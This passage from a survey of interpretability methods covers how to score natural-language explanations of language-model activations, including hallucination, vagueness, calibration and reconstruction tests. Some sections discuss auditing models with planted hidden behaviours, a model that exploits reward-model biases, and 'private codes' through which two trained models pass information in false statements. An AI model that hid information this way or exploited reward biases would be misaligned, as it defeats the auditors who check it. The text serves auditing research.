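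When $\rho$ is below 1, the formula also lowers the score less for a contradicted claim than for an ungrounded one of the same weight. Five grounded and five ungrounded claims score 0.50, but five grounded and five contradicted claims score 0.67. An auditor would usually want contradicted claims to lower the score more, since they are known to conflict with the evidence.

Kamelhar tested the method on FEVER, a public collection of claims that people labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or lacking enough information. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 of 200 cases scored high enough to be released unchanged. When complementary claims counted as ungrounded, only 18 did. Kamelhar considers this drop the strongest argument for giving complementary claims their own class.

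The result shows how much the rule matters, but not that the lenient treatment is correct. FEVER has no label for complementary claims, so no human judgement supports the other 82 approvals. Opus classed 44% of the claims that lacked enough information as complementary. It recognised only 6% of the refuted claims as contradicted, and Kamelhar notes that it tends to treat ambiguous claims as complementary instead. Any refuted claim classed as complementary raises the score. In a smaller test on 50 claims, GPT-5.4 recognised 31% of the refuted claims and rarely used the complementary class, and removing the class changed none of the decisions. The effect of a scoring rule therefore depends on how the judge uses its categories.

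When scoring explanations of language models, the evidence weights could make a claim that an intervention supports count for more than one that merely fits the context. This would reduce the reward for guessing from general knowledge. In the test on 200 cases, giving every claim the same weight changed nothing, because each case had only one claim. Kamelhar therefore also ran FEVER tests in which a model wrote a short summary and the judge split it into three to seven claims, so that the weights could matter. Overall, Kamelhar concludes that the weights did not always help in small tests with short claims.

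### Changing the rubric after disagreements

An evaluator can also write more specific rules about which unsupported answers are acceptable. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) do this in *MISHAP-Bench* for models that answer questions about audio clips. Many of their 12,000 questions invite the model to make something up. One asks which microphone someone used to record breaking glass. The clip can't reveal this, so an answer that names a microphone would fit the context and be hard to refute.

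The benchmark has a rubric for each question, in the form "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". An answer that makes a specific claim without evidence, such as naming a microphone, counts as hallucinated, while one that says the model can't tell counts as grounded.

To improve the rubrics, Soi and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 1,000 responses. They illustrate the process with a solo piano recording and a question about the violin technique in it. Under a first rubric, the judge might accept only answers that correct the false premise, and so reject "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", which a person would accept. The researchers would then broaden the rubric so that the judge accepts this answer but still rejects invented details about a violin.

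Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar change when they graded audits of a model that exploits reward-model biases. An audit succeeded if it established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Their original grading rules gave too little credit to audits that showed this from the model's internal states instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of the researchers then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with them.

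Rules revised this way can fit the labelled examples better than they fit new ones, especially with only 22 examples. A fair test of agreement needs reports that weren't used to revise the rules.

Even with a better rubric, the reference can be incomplete. The judge in *MISHAP-Bench* reads a description of the clip instead of hearing the audio, so it could mark a model as hallucinating for correctly reporting a faint background sound that the description omits. For questions about general knowledge, the judge can search the web for more evidence. In the awards ceremony example, a search could show whether the ceremony took place in Los Angeles, but not whether the target model's activation encoded the city.

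The benchmark also gives one verdict per response, and its hallucination rate, 36.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, is the share of responses that the judge classifies as hallucinated. By that standard, explainers A and B get the same verdict, hallucinated. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, only about 60% of explanations with ten claims would pass. Separate verdicts for each claim are more informative for long explanations.

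### How LoRAcles are scored

A *LoRAcle* is a language model that reads an adapter's weights and answers questions about what fine-tuning taught the model. In *LoRAcles*, researchers fine-tune many adapters on small sets of documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. One training question is "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?" The reference answer for one adapter describes practical advice on managing asthma.

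The LoRAcle learns to make the reference answer more probable. If the documents contain a fact that the reference omits, training does not reward the LoRAcle for reporting it.

The same thing happens in tests on models with hidden behaviours. The model card *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, using the "canonical IA-paper rubric". This is presumably the yes/no prompt of Shenoy and colleagues, which gives a "no" to any report of something other than the planted behaviour, whether the report is true or invented. The card lists no separate category for true reports of other behaviours.

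The card summarises the verdicts with the *rollout mean*, the share of all answers that match the planted behaviour, and *any-match*, the share of models for which at least one answer does. For a LoRAcle trained on 25,000 adapters, the rollout mean on the 56 AuditBench models was 9.8% and any-match was 30.4%. The rollout mean works like the strict rule because every answer about something else lowers it. Answers that don't match, including complete inventions, never lower any-match, so extra attempts can only raise it.

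*LoRAcle KL-distill N5k* reports any-match scores of 0.701 for one later version and 0.728 for another. These are large improvements in finding planted behaviours, but neither score shows how many of the unmatched claims were true, so the rate of hallucination could be high or low. *LoRAcles* warns that the method is prone to hallucination and brings out only the most salient changes.

*LoRAcle*, the card for a version that reads adapters for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, instead reports the LoRAcle's loss on the reference answers for 181 fine-tunes that it never saw in training. A lower loss means that the LoRAcle predicts the reference answer better. This test doesn't require grading the LoRAcle's own claims.

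| What the LoRAcle receives | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tune in question | 1.80 |
| Random numbers | 2.49 |
| Weights of a different fine-tune | 2.68 |

The difference of 0.88 between the first and last rows means that each token of the reference answer is, on average, about 2.4 times as probable with the right weights as with the wrong ones. With random numbers, the LoRAcle falls back on generic predictions, but another fine-tune's weights mislead it. These results are good evidence that it reads information from the weights.

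In this test, the reference supplies the whole answer, so additional claims never arise and the test can't measure how often the LoRAcle adds false details when it writes freely. According to the card, the LoRAcle recovers topics reliably but may attach the wrong name to a correct event.

### Estimating the credit from a sample

Evaluators can estimate $w$ from a sample instead of assuming a value for it, as each scoring rule does. Suppose explainer A makes 1,000 claims in the same proportions as before, so 300 are additional. The evaluator picks 60 of these at random and investigates them, for example by intervening on the model or searching its training data. If 12 are true, the best estimate of $w$ is 20%, which puts A's precision at 46%. The 95% interval for $w$ is about 12% to 32%, which gives A a precision of about 43.5% to 49.5%. The top of that range is just below B's 50%, if the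 other verdicts are correct.

The sample has to be random, because the claims that are easiest to investigate may be true more or less often than the rest. It should also include enough claims of each kind. If additional claims were true at roughly the Opus 4.6 NLA's rates (64% for themes and 24% for details), A's precision would be 59% if they were all themes, which is higher than B's, but 47% if they were all details, which is lower.

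Some additional claims will remain undetermined even after this extra work. If 12 of the 60 were true, 28 false and 20 undetermined, the share of true claims in the sample could be from 20% to 53%. Even without sampling error, A's precision would be between 46% and 56%, and the evaluator could not tell which explainer was more precise.

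## Vague answers, omissions and their trade-off with hallucination

An explainer can make fewer false claims by reading the activation better or by including less information. If it leaves out the host and date of the awards ceremony, it can't get them wrong. On the clinical summaries, Zhao and colleagues' explainer fabricated patient names far less often than the question-trained ones, but it also usually gave no name. A hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so evaluations also need a measure of how much information the explanation gives.

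Suppose the reference for the awards sentence lists four facts: there was an awards ceremony, it was the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, the date was March 9, 2002, and Carl Reiner hosted. (The earlier table counted the name of the awards and their number as two facts.)

| Explanation | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An award ceremony was held" | 0% | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
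| All four facts, but with Steve Martin as host | 25% | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The vague explanation has the better hallucination rate, although it would fit thousands of other ceremonies. F1 favours the full one, but it also rewards guessing. If each claim concerns a different fact in the reference, then

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2s}{n+r}$$

where $s$ is the number of correct claims, $n$ the number of claims and $r$ the number of facts. One more claim, with probability $p$ of being correct, raises F1 on average whenever $p$ is greater than half the current F1. An explainer that has written only "an award ceremony was held" therefore gains by adding any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

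An auditor who acts on each claim would probably want a higher threshold for making a claim. A scoring rule can set this threshold by giving a point for each correct claim and subtracting $\lambda$ points for each false one. A claim is then worth making if its probability $p$ of being correct is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 80% for $\lambda = 4$. An explainer can follow this rule only if it has a good estimate of $p$.

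### A test with a complete list of facts

Recall is only as good as the list of facts behind it. Santillana used Formula 1 racing because public timing data makes it possible to list the checkable facts about a decision. For an undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival in order to get ahead, they include both drivers' pit laps, the outcome and the time gained. Six large language models received the data and explained decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. These were the results in Portuguese:

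| Model | Claims per explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.3 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok has the highest precision and the lowest F1, while Claude has the lowest precision and the highest F1. Grok's ranks reflect small differences, since it leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on precision and the five lowest F1 scores are within 0.04 of one another. Claude's lead in recall is much larger.

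Comparing Grok's results in Spanish and Portuguese gives clearer evidence. Its precision was nearly the same in both languages (0.901 and 0.887), but its recall was 0.710 in Spanish and 0.462 in Portuguese. A score based only on precision would have missed most of this difference.

Santillana also tested whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them. Five of the models received a new English prompt with instructions to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Grok's recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88. This is a strange result for a prompt requesting more facts. I/O failures in the scoring could produce the same pattern, because an explanation from which no claims are extracted lowers recall without adding errors. Santillana reports that such failures distorted one ranking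 until a rescoring fixed it.

Precision and F1 diverged in the same way for weather forecasts, but less sharply because a forecast has fewer facts to omit. In summaries of whole races, the models tended to have the opposite problem of making unsupported claims. DeepSeek covered 42% of the facts, but only 49% of its claims had support.

Checking an explanation against a complete list of facts can still miss invented details. The claim extractor recognised only certain types of fact, such as pit laps and finishing positions. One model identified a driver's protected teammate as Verstappen and said the move affected the championship. The data contained neither detail, but the explanation still got perfect precision because the extractor had no category for them.

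Precision and recall trade off when an explainer's knowledge stays the same and it can only vary how much of it is stated. Both can rise when the explainer improves. After fine-tuning on explanations of this kind, a model with only a billion parameters reached a precision of 0.994 and a recall of 0.968, though Santillana cautions that the model may have learned to copy the templates behind its training examples.

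### Vague explanations of activations

Nobody has a complete list of the facts in an activation, so researchers usually have a judge rate vagueness directly. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested a publicly released oracle on the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Their judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic. A typical generic answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true for many mathematics problems.

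Other answers were specific and wrong. When the target model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by hens. The workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the oracles hallucinate confidently when a question pushes them to be specific. An oracle that lacks information can thus either answer vaguely or hallucinate, and the wording of the question may determine which.

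Training against false claims can make an explainer's output vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout the training of their NLAs. False claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. For the Korean-language event with the Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA had invented links to Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised NLA described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

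In this example the vaguer text is arguably better, because the details it omits were wrong. Vagueness is a loss when the explainer leaves out a detail it could have given correctly. Bazzani and Mossing therefore limited the penalty to the last 50 rounds. A judge's vagueness rating then rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and the accuracy of checkable claims still improved substantially. However, the NLAs became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

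The judge's instructions in that final phase show how hard it is to reward both detail and accuracy. Vague but true statements get almost no credit, which discourages empty explanations. But a short explanation with no errors scores higher than a detailed one with some, so leaving out a doubtful claim can still raise the score.

### Hallucination and vagueness in AObench

Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure both problems in activation oracles. It has eleven tests, including one for whether answers depend on the activation rather than on the tokens alone. The hallucination score is an average of four of them, each first put on a common scale. Higher is better, so the score measures how well an oracle avoids the errors in these tests:

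| Test | What it checks | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Not Obviously Wrong | whether the oracle invents specific, unsupported details about the model's reasoning | invention |
| Identify Problem Domain | whether it gets the subject completely wrong, such as hen houses for ice cubes | invention or a gross misreading |
| Detect Missing Info | whether it notices that a question lacks a key piece of information | an invented gap, or a real one overlooked |
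| Predict Hidden Number | whether it can name numbers in an equation from the equation's activations | a guess or a misreading |

The average therefore reflects both invented details and other errors, so a score of 84.6% doesn't mean that 15.4% of the oracle's claims are hallucinations. An oracle that fails to notice that a piece of information is missing scores lower, even though it has invented nothing. Reading numbers more accurately would raise its score even if it invented just as many details elsewhere.

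Bauer and colleagues report that their changes to the training raised the hallucination score from 68.8% to 84.6%. Hallucination initially got worse with the new question dataset, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Specific claims are easier to recognise as false, so an oracle can look less accurate just because it has become less vague. Bauer and colleagues describe the rise from 68.8% as steady "after accounting for this", which suggests that 68.8% is the score after the initial setback. If so, the gain over the original oracle is smaller than 15.8 points.

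Since the score averages four tests, a gain of 15.8 points could come from a gain of about 63 points on one test. That seems unlikely, because Bauer and colleagues found that scores improved on most of AObench's tests and that no single test produced the overall gain. Still, anyone who wants to know how often an oracle invents details should look at Not Obviously Wrong separately.

The vagueness score comes from another test, Response Specificity, in which a judge assesses whether a description of the model's reasoning is concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable. A higher score means a less vague answer, and 0 is chance. The score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which still leaves a lot of room for improvement. The new dataset and the use of several layers accounted for most of the gain.

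The hallucination rate also fell roughly linearly as the oracle received activations from more tokens. This is a better way to lower the rate than making its answers more cautious, because it gives the oracle more information. Many facts about a model's reasoning are probably spread over dozens of tokens, and an oracle given activations from only one token has to guess the rest or leave it out.

Bauer and colleagues had less success when they tried to train directly for good answers. They gave a judge a rubric covering whether an answer changed with the context, was specific and falsifiable, added insight, avoided obvious errors and followed instructions, but they struggled to get the judge to label good and bad answers correctly. Training on its judgements improved some test scores and lowered others, and some runs collapsed into repetitive outputs.

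This also limits how far the benchmark's own scores can be trusted, since some of its tests rely on language-model judges. Bauer and colleagues recommend checking judgements of vagueness by hand and reading a sample of answers from every new oracle.

### Keeping only the answers that samples agree on

Another way to reduce false claims is *abstention*, which means giving no answer when the evidence is too weak. Activation oracles rarely abstain on their own, so researchers need a measure of confidence to decide which answers to keep. One measure is how well an oracle's answers agree when it is given the same question about the same activation several times. The answers can differ because a language model generates its words partly at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how random they are.

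Bauer and colleagues applied this *consensus sampling* to the Taboo models. They took ten answers per item and kept the item only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained.

For 1,000 items, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| At least 80% agreement | 183 | 11 | 806 |

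The filter removes almost all the wrong answers and about three fifths of the correct ones. This lowers the oracle's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.31. But if a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a correct one gains, the filter raises the total from −1,670 points to about +139. Which result matters depends on what an auditor would do with a wrong word. Reporting precision together with the share of items answered lets readers decide for themselves.

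The Taboo task suits this method because each answer is one word. With longer explanations, the same filter would favour vague claims, because themes recur more easily than details, as they do across neighbouring tokens. An evaluator should check how specific the remaining claims are before concluding that the filter improved the explanation.

### Calibration

If eight out of ten samples agree, this can be read as an 80% chance that the answer is right only if the explainer is *calibrated*, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested calibration on four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models. The test used 20 secret words, and each method answered 6,000 questions per oracle.

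They measured calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. An oracle that is right 22% of the time could get a perfect ECE of 0 by always stating a confidence of 22%, but that wouldn't help anyone choose between answers. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance).

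The table gives the range over the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
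| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help identify its wrong answers. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. The probabilities it assigned to the confidence labels were somewhat more informative, so the oracles carry some information about their own errors that their written numbers don't show.

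The last method gives the oracle all 20 candidate words and compares their probabilities. It is the most accurate method, and on every oracle at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. Its results also show that a vague answer doesn't prove that information is missing. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". In 32% to 48% of these cases, comparing the candidates found the right word. But an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't use this method, because they have no list of candidates.

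A fixed yes/no threshold can hide information in a similar way. On a test for flattery of the user's opinions, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle tended to answer "No" regardless of its input. Its accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

For free text without labelled examples, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between samples drawn at temperature 1. For Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.613 to 0.054, while accuracy stayed at about 21–22%. At the lower temperature, the samples agreed far more often than they were right. A rule such as "keep answers with 80% agreement" therefore needs a stated temperature and a check against known answers.

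Five labelled secret words were enough to choose a reasonable temperature, but calibration doesn't always carry over to new words. On Qwen3-8B, one standard correction fitted to ten words raised the ECE on the other ten from 0.061 to 0.094. When the same words appeared in both halves of the data, that correction lowered the ECE to 0.024. Accuracy on this model also varied widely between words, from 12% for "rock" to 83% for "moon". An auditor's real target is more like a new word than one already used for calibration, and probably differs from the calibration examples in even more ways.

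### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Repeated samples come from the same explainer, so they can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a filter keeps a word only if at least eight of ten samples agree on it. If the explainer gives a particular wrong word 90% of the time for one activation, the filter has a 93% chance of keeping that word. If it gives the right word half the time for another activation, the filter has only about a 5% chance of keeping the right word.

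Jakkli and colleagues may have seen such a bias when they asked an oracle which number a model was about to produce. It answered "the number 10" for problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408, and to a second question it often answered 12. Sampling it again might well produce the same answers. They note that the correct number could still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they didn't test this rigorously.

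Training can create a bias of this kind for one particular concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that each had a secret word. One might expect an oracle to become especially good at reading the model it trained on. For models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the Taboo task, the opposite happened:

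| Oracle's training activations | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. These oracles were often confident in a different word. Resampling would therefore tend to repeat the wrong answer, and an auditor would have no warning that the oracle had a blind spot for this word.

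Ordinary question answering provides more direct evidence about agreement. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. A detector based on agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for these consistent ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in better models.

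A second model can help detect consistent errors, because models often don't share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Adding this second probe improved the detection of consistent errors in all their main tests.

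An independent second opinion is harder to get for explanations of activations, because the second explainer has to read the target model's activations and most explainers are copies of that model. Two copies trained on the same questions could share a bias, so their agreement may be little better evidence than agreement between samples from one copy. An explainer built from another model family, as in some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, would be a more independent check if its training data also differed.

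## Testing claims by rebuilding the activation

In a natural language autoencoder, a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation must carry information about that activation. The check needs no reference or judge, and it works for any activation. However, successful reconstruction does not show that the claims in the explanation are true.

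That step fails because the reconstructor only has to work out which activation the text belongs to. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a large man even though it misdescribes him. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* contrasts reconstruction with checks by intervention. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an attribution graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas". They replaced the Texas feature with a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would have been unlikely if the account had been wrong. A reconstructor is a less independent check, because it learned to read explanations written by the verbalizer it is supposed to check.

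Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to measure how well explanations identify activations. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the right explanation and from eight explanations of other conversations. The right explanation gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. An NLA can score this well even if most of what it writes is false.

### An NLA that starts from false statements

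The clearest evidence comes from the replication on Qwen2.5-7B, which changed only the summaries for the warm start. Claude had to write related but entirely false statements instead of describing the features that matter for predicting the next words. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Training then continued as usual.

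| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, according to a judge that gave partial credit. The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. In the normal NLA, training for better reconstruction made true claims rarer.

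One possible reason is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The forum post *nla thought anchors* found instead that the first sentence mattered most, so the important part may depend on the NLA or the task. The other possible reason is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns the pattern.

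Reconstruction training removes some bad text. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The NLA dropped the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. A sentence that is always the same takes up space without giving any information about the activation. But a false statement that changes with the text can help the reconstructor, in which case the training does not push the NLA to remove it.

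These results come from a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, despite an FVE of only 0.61. The models and judges differ too much for a close comparison, but an NLA with a higher FVE is clearly not always more truthful.

### Deleting or changing a single claim

An explanation that contains false claims might still score well overall, mainly because of its true ones. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The trend was noisy in individual transcripts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. True claims are also more often about themes, so part of the difference may be between themes and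 details rather than between true and false claims.

Dingeto changes a claim instead of deleting it, which keeps the rest of the explanation intact. The test uses a normalised reconstruction score:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here $\cos(\hat h, h)$ measures how closely the reconstruction $\hat h$ and the activation $h$ point in the same direction. The floor is the average of this measure for reconstructions paired with the wrong activations. A score of 0 is therefore chance, and 1 is perfect. If $z$ is the explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with only claim $c$ changed, the drop is

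$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim is reconstruction-dependent if changing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a chosen threshold. For example, if changing "Carl Reiner hosted" to "Steve Martin hosted" lowers the score by 0.04, from 0.84 to 0.80, the claim is reconstruction-dependent at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

Dingeto applied this flip test to 1,517 specific claims in explanations of web text from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but very few claims passed.

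| Threshold | Reconstruction-dependent claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The edits have to be precise. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68.4% of the time, and its invalid edits usually rewrote neighbouring material too. These extra changes made about seven times as many claims look reconstruction-dependent. The editor used for the table made valid edits 99.3% of the time. A simpler version of the test, which replaces the claim's words with neutral filler and needs no editor, agreed almost perfectly with the flip test.

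The figure of about 2% is a lower bound. In a control, Dingeto tested reconstruction on a topic that the activation was certain to encode, and it detected the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed specific claims at the same rate, the measured 2.1% would imply a true share of about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different procedure and tested a topic instead of a detail. Probes also recovered little specific information from single activations, about 6% after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general topic, so many of the details were probably not in the activation in a form that a simple probe could read.

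The flip test can also miss claims that support each other. In the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, one test replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once. FVE fell by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 when the topics and style changed but the specifics stayed. In one explanation, Bing Maps became Stripe and Redmond became Austin, and FVE fell by 0.89. If only Redmond had changed, the reconstructor might still have got most of the information it needed from "Bing Maps". Specific claims can therefore have a large combined effect on FVE even when hardly any of them has much effect alone. Swapping Bing Maps for Stripe also changes the apparent subject from maps to payments, which may account for part of the 0.89 drop.

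### Why one false word costs so little

Denamganaï tested the same weakness by checking whether an explanation gives a closer reconstruction than a version with one altered claim. For example, one explanation said that a user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the closer reconstruction in 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with chance.

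Geometry explains why. The reconstruction from the original text already points about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. If $e$ is the old error and $m$ is a movement at exactly a right angle to it, the new error $e'$ satisfies

$$\cos e' = \cos e \,\cos m$$

With $e = 22°$ and $m = 1.6°$, the new error is about 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same increase, 0.06 degrees, for rival explanations with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. An explanation of another conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

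The 60.2% is harder to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text did not support 92.6% of the claims in explanations from what appears to be the same NLA, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. If the reconstructor always picked a true claim over a false one and picked at random between two false ones, it would score 60% when a fifth of the original claims were true. The tiny changes in the error are better evidence that the reconstructor is insensitive to single claims.

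### Rewording the explanation

A reconstructor could also succeed by using information hidden in the wording, such as an odd choice of synonyms or the order of the points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and altered versions did not widen during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove content, so the drop is weak evidence of a hidden code.

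Dingeto made similar changes to the Qwen explanations:

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor clearly depends on what the words mean. Word order carries ordinary meaning, so the large loss from shuffling doesn't prove that the order holds a secret code.

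Denamganaï used a model that had not been trained with the NLA to rewrite the NLA's explanations. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as swapping in another conversation's explanation would, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, although a judge considered their meaning unchanged. Nothing in the text showed which rewrites would do this, so the explanations could still hide a small amount of information in their wording.

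These tests can rule out most codes that depend on exact wording, but not a code made of false statements. If "Mia will paint" stands for something else, a paraphrase or a French translation will probably still mention painting, and the reconstructor could decode either one.

### Private codes between the two models

Dingeto found this second kind of code in the synthetic sandbox, where the small target model reads template stories like the one about Mia and her compass. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can develop their own convention without any intent to hide information. If the verbalizer writes "market" for some of the activations where the place is a forest, the reconstructor can learn to produce those activations from "market". The reward is then as high as if the verbalizer had written "forest".

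Such *private codes* appeared in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on a second set about a marketplace. Dingeto detected them by comparing, for each kind of detail, how often the reconstruction depended on the claim with how often the claim was true. Where the codes appeared, the first rate was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the second. One code in the marketplace stories, like "paint" in the story about Mia, was a detail that the activation could not have contained.

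To check that the convention was specific to this pair, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's explanations. The share of coded claims that were reconstruction-dependent fell from 53%–89% with the original reconstructor to 8%–23% with the independent one. True claims remained reconstruction-dependent, but their rate would also have fallen if the independent reconstructor were simply weaker. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently phrased descriptions.

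This swap is a much better test than reconstruction by the original pair, because a reconstructor that never learned a code can't use it. But two reconstructors that learned from similar summaries could share a misleading convention, such as treating any invented Korean king as a sign of Korean history. The swap would then correctly show that the claim is informative, but not that it is true.

It is not clear how common private codes are in full-sized NLAs. Dingeto attributes the poor result for the released Qwen NLA mainly to details missing from the activation, not to codes. The experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B suggests that codes do play a role, since replacing all the specifics made the reconstruction much worse even though a judge had found about 90% of them false. Some of those specifics may be wrong but still informative, like "Steve Martin". An independent reconstructor could use them too,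 so swapping one in would help to separate such claims from codes that work only for the original pair.

### Steering the model with an edited explanation

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into an intervention on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They tested the claim in four steps:

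1. Rewrite every part of the explanation related to the rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Run both versions through the reconstructor, and subtract the original result from the edited one to get a direction $\Delta$.
3. Add this direction to the activation $h$ at the end of the first line, with a strength $\alpha$:

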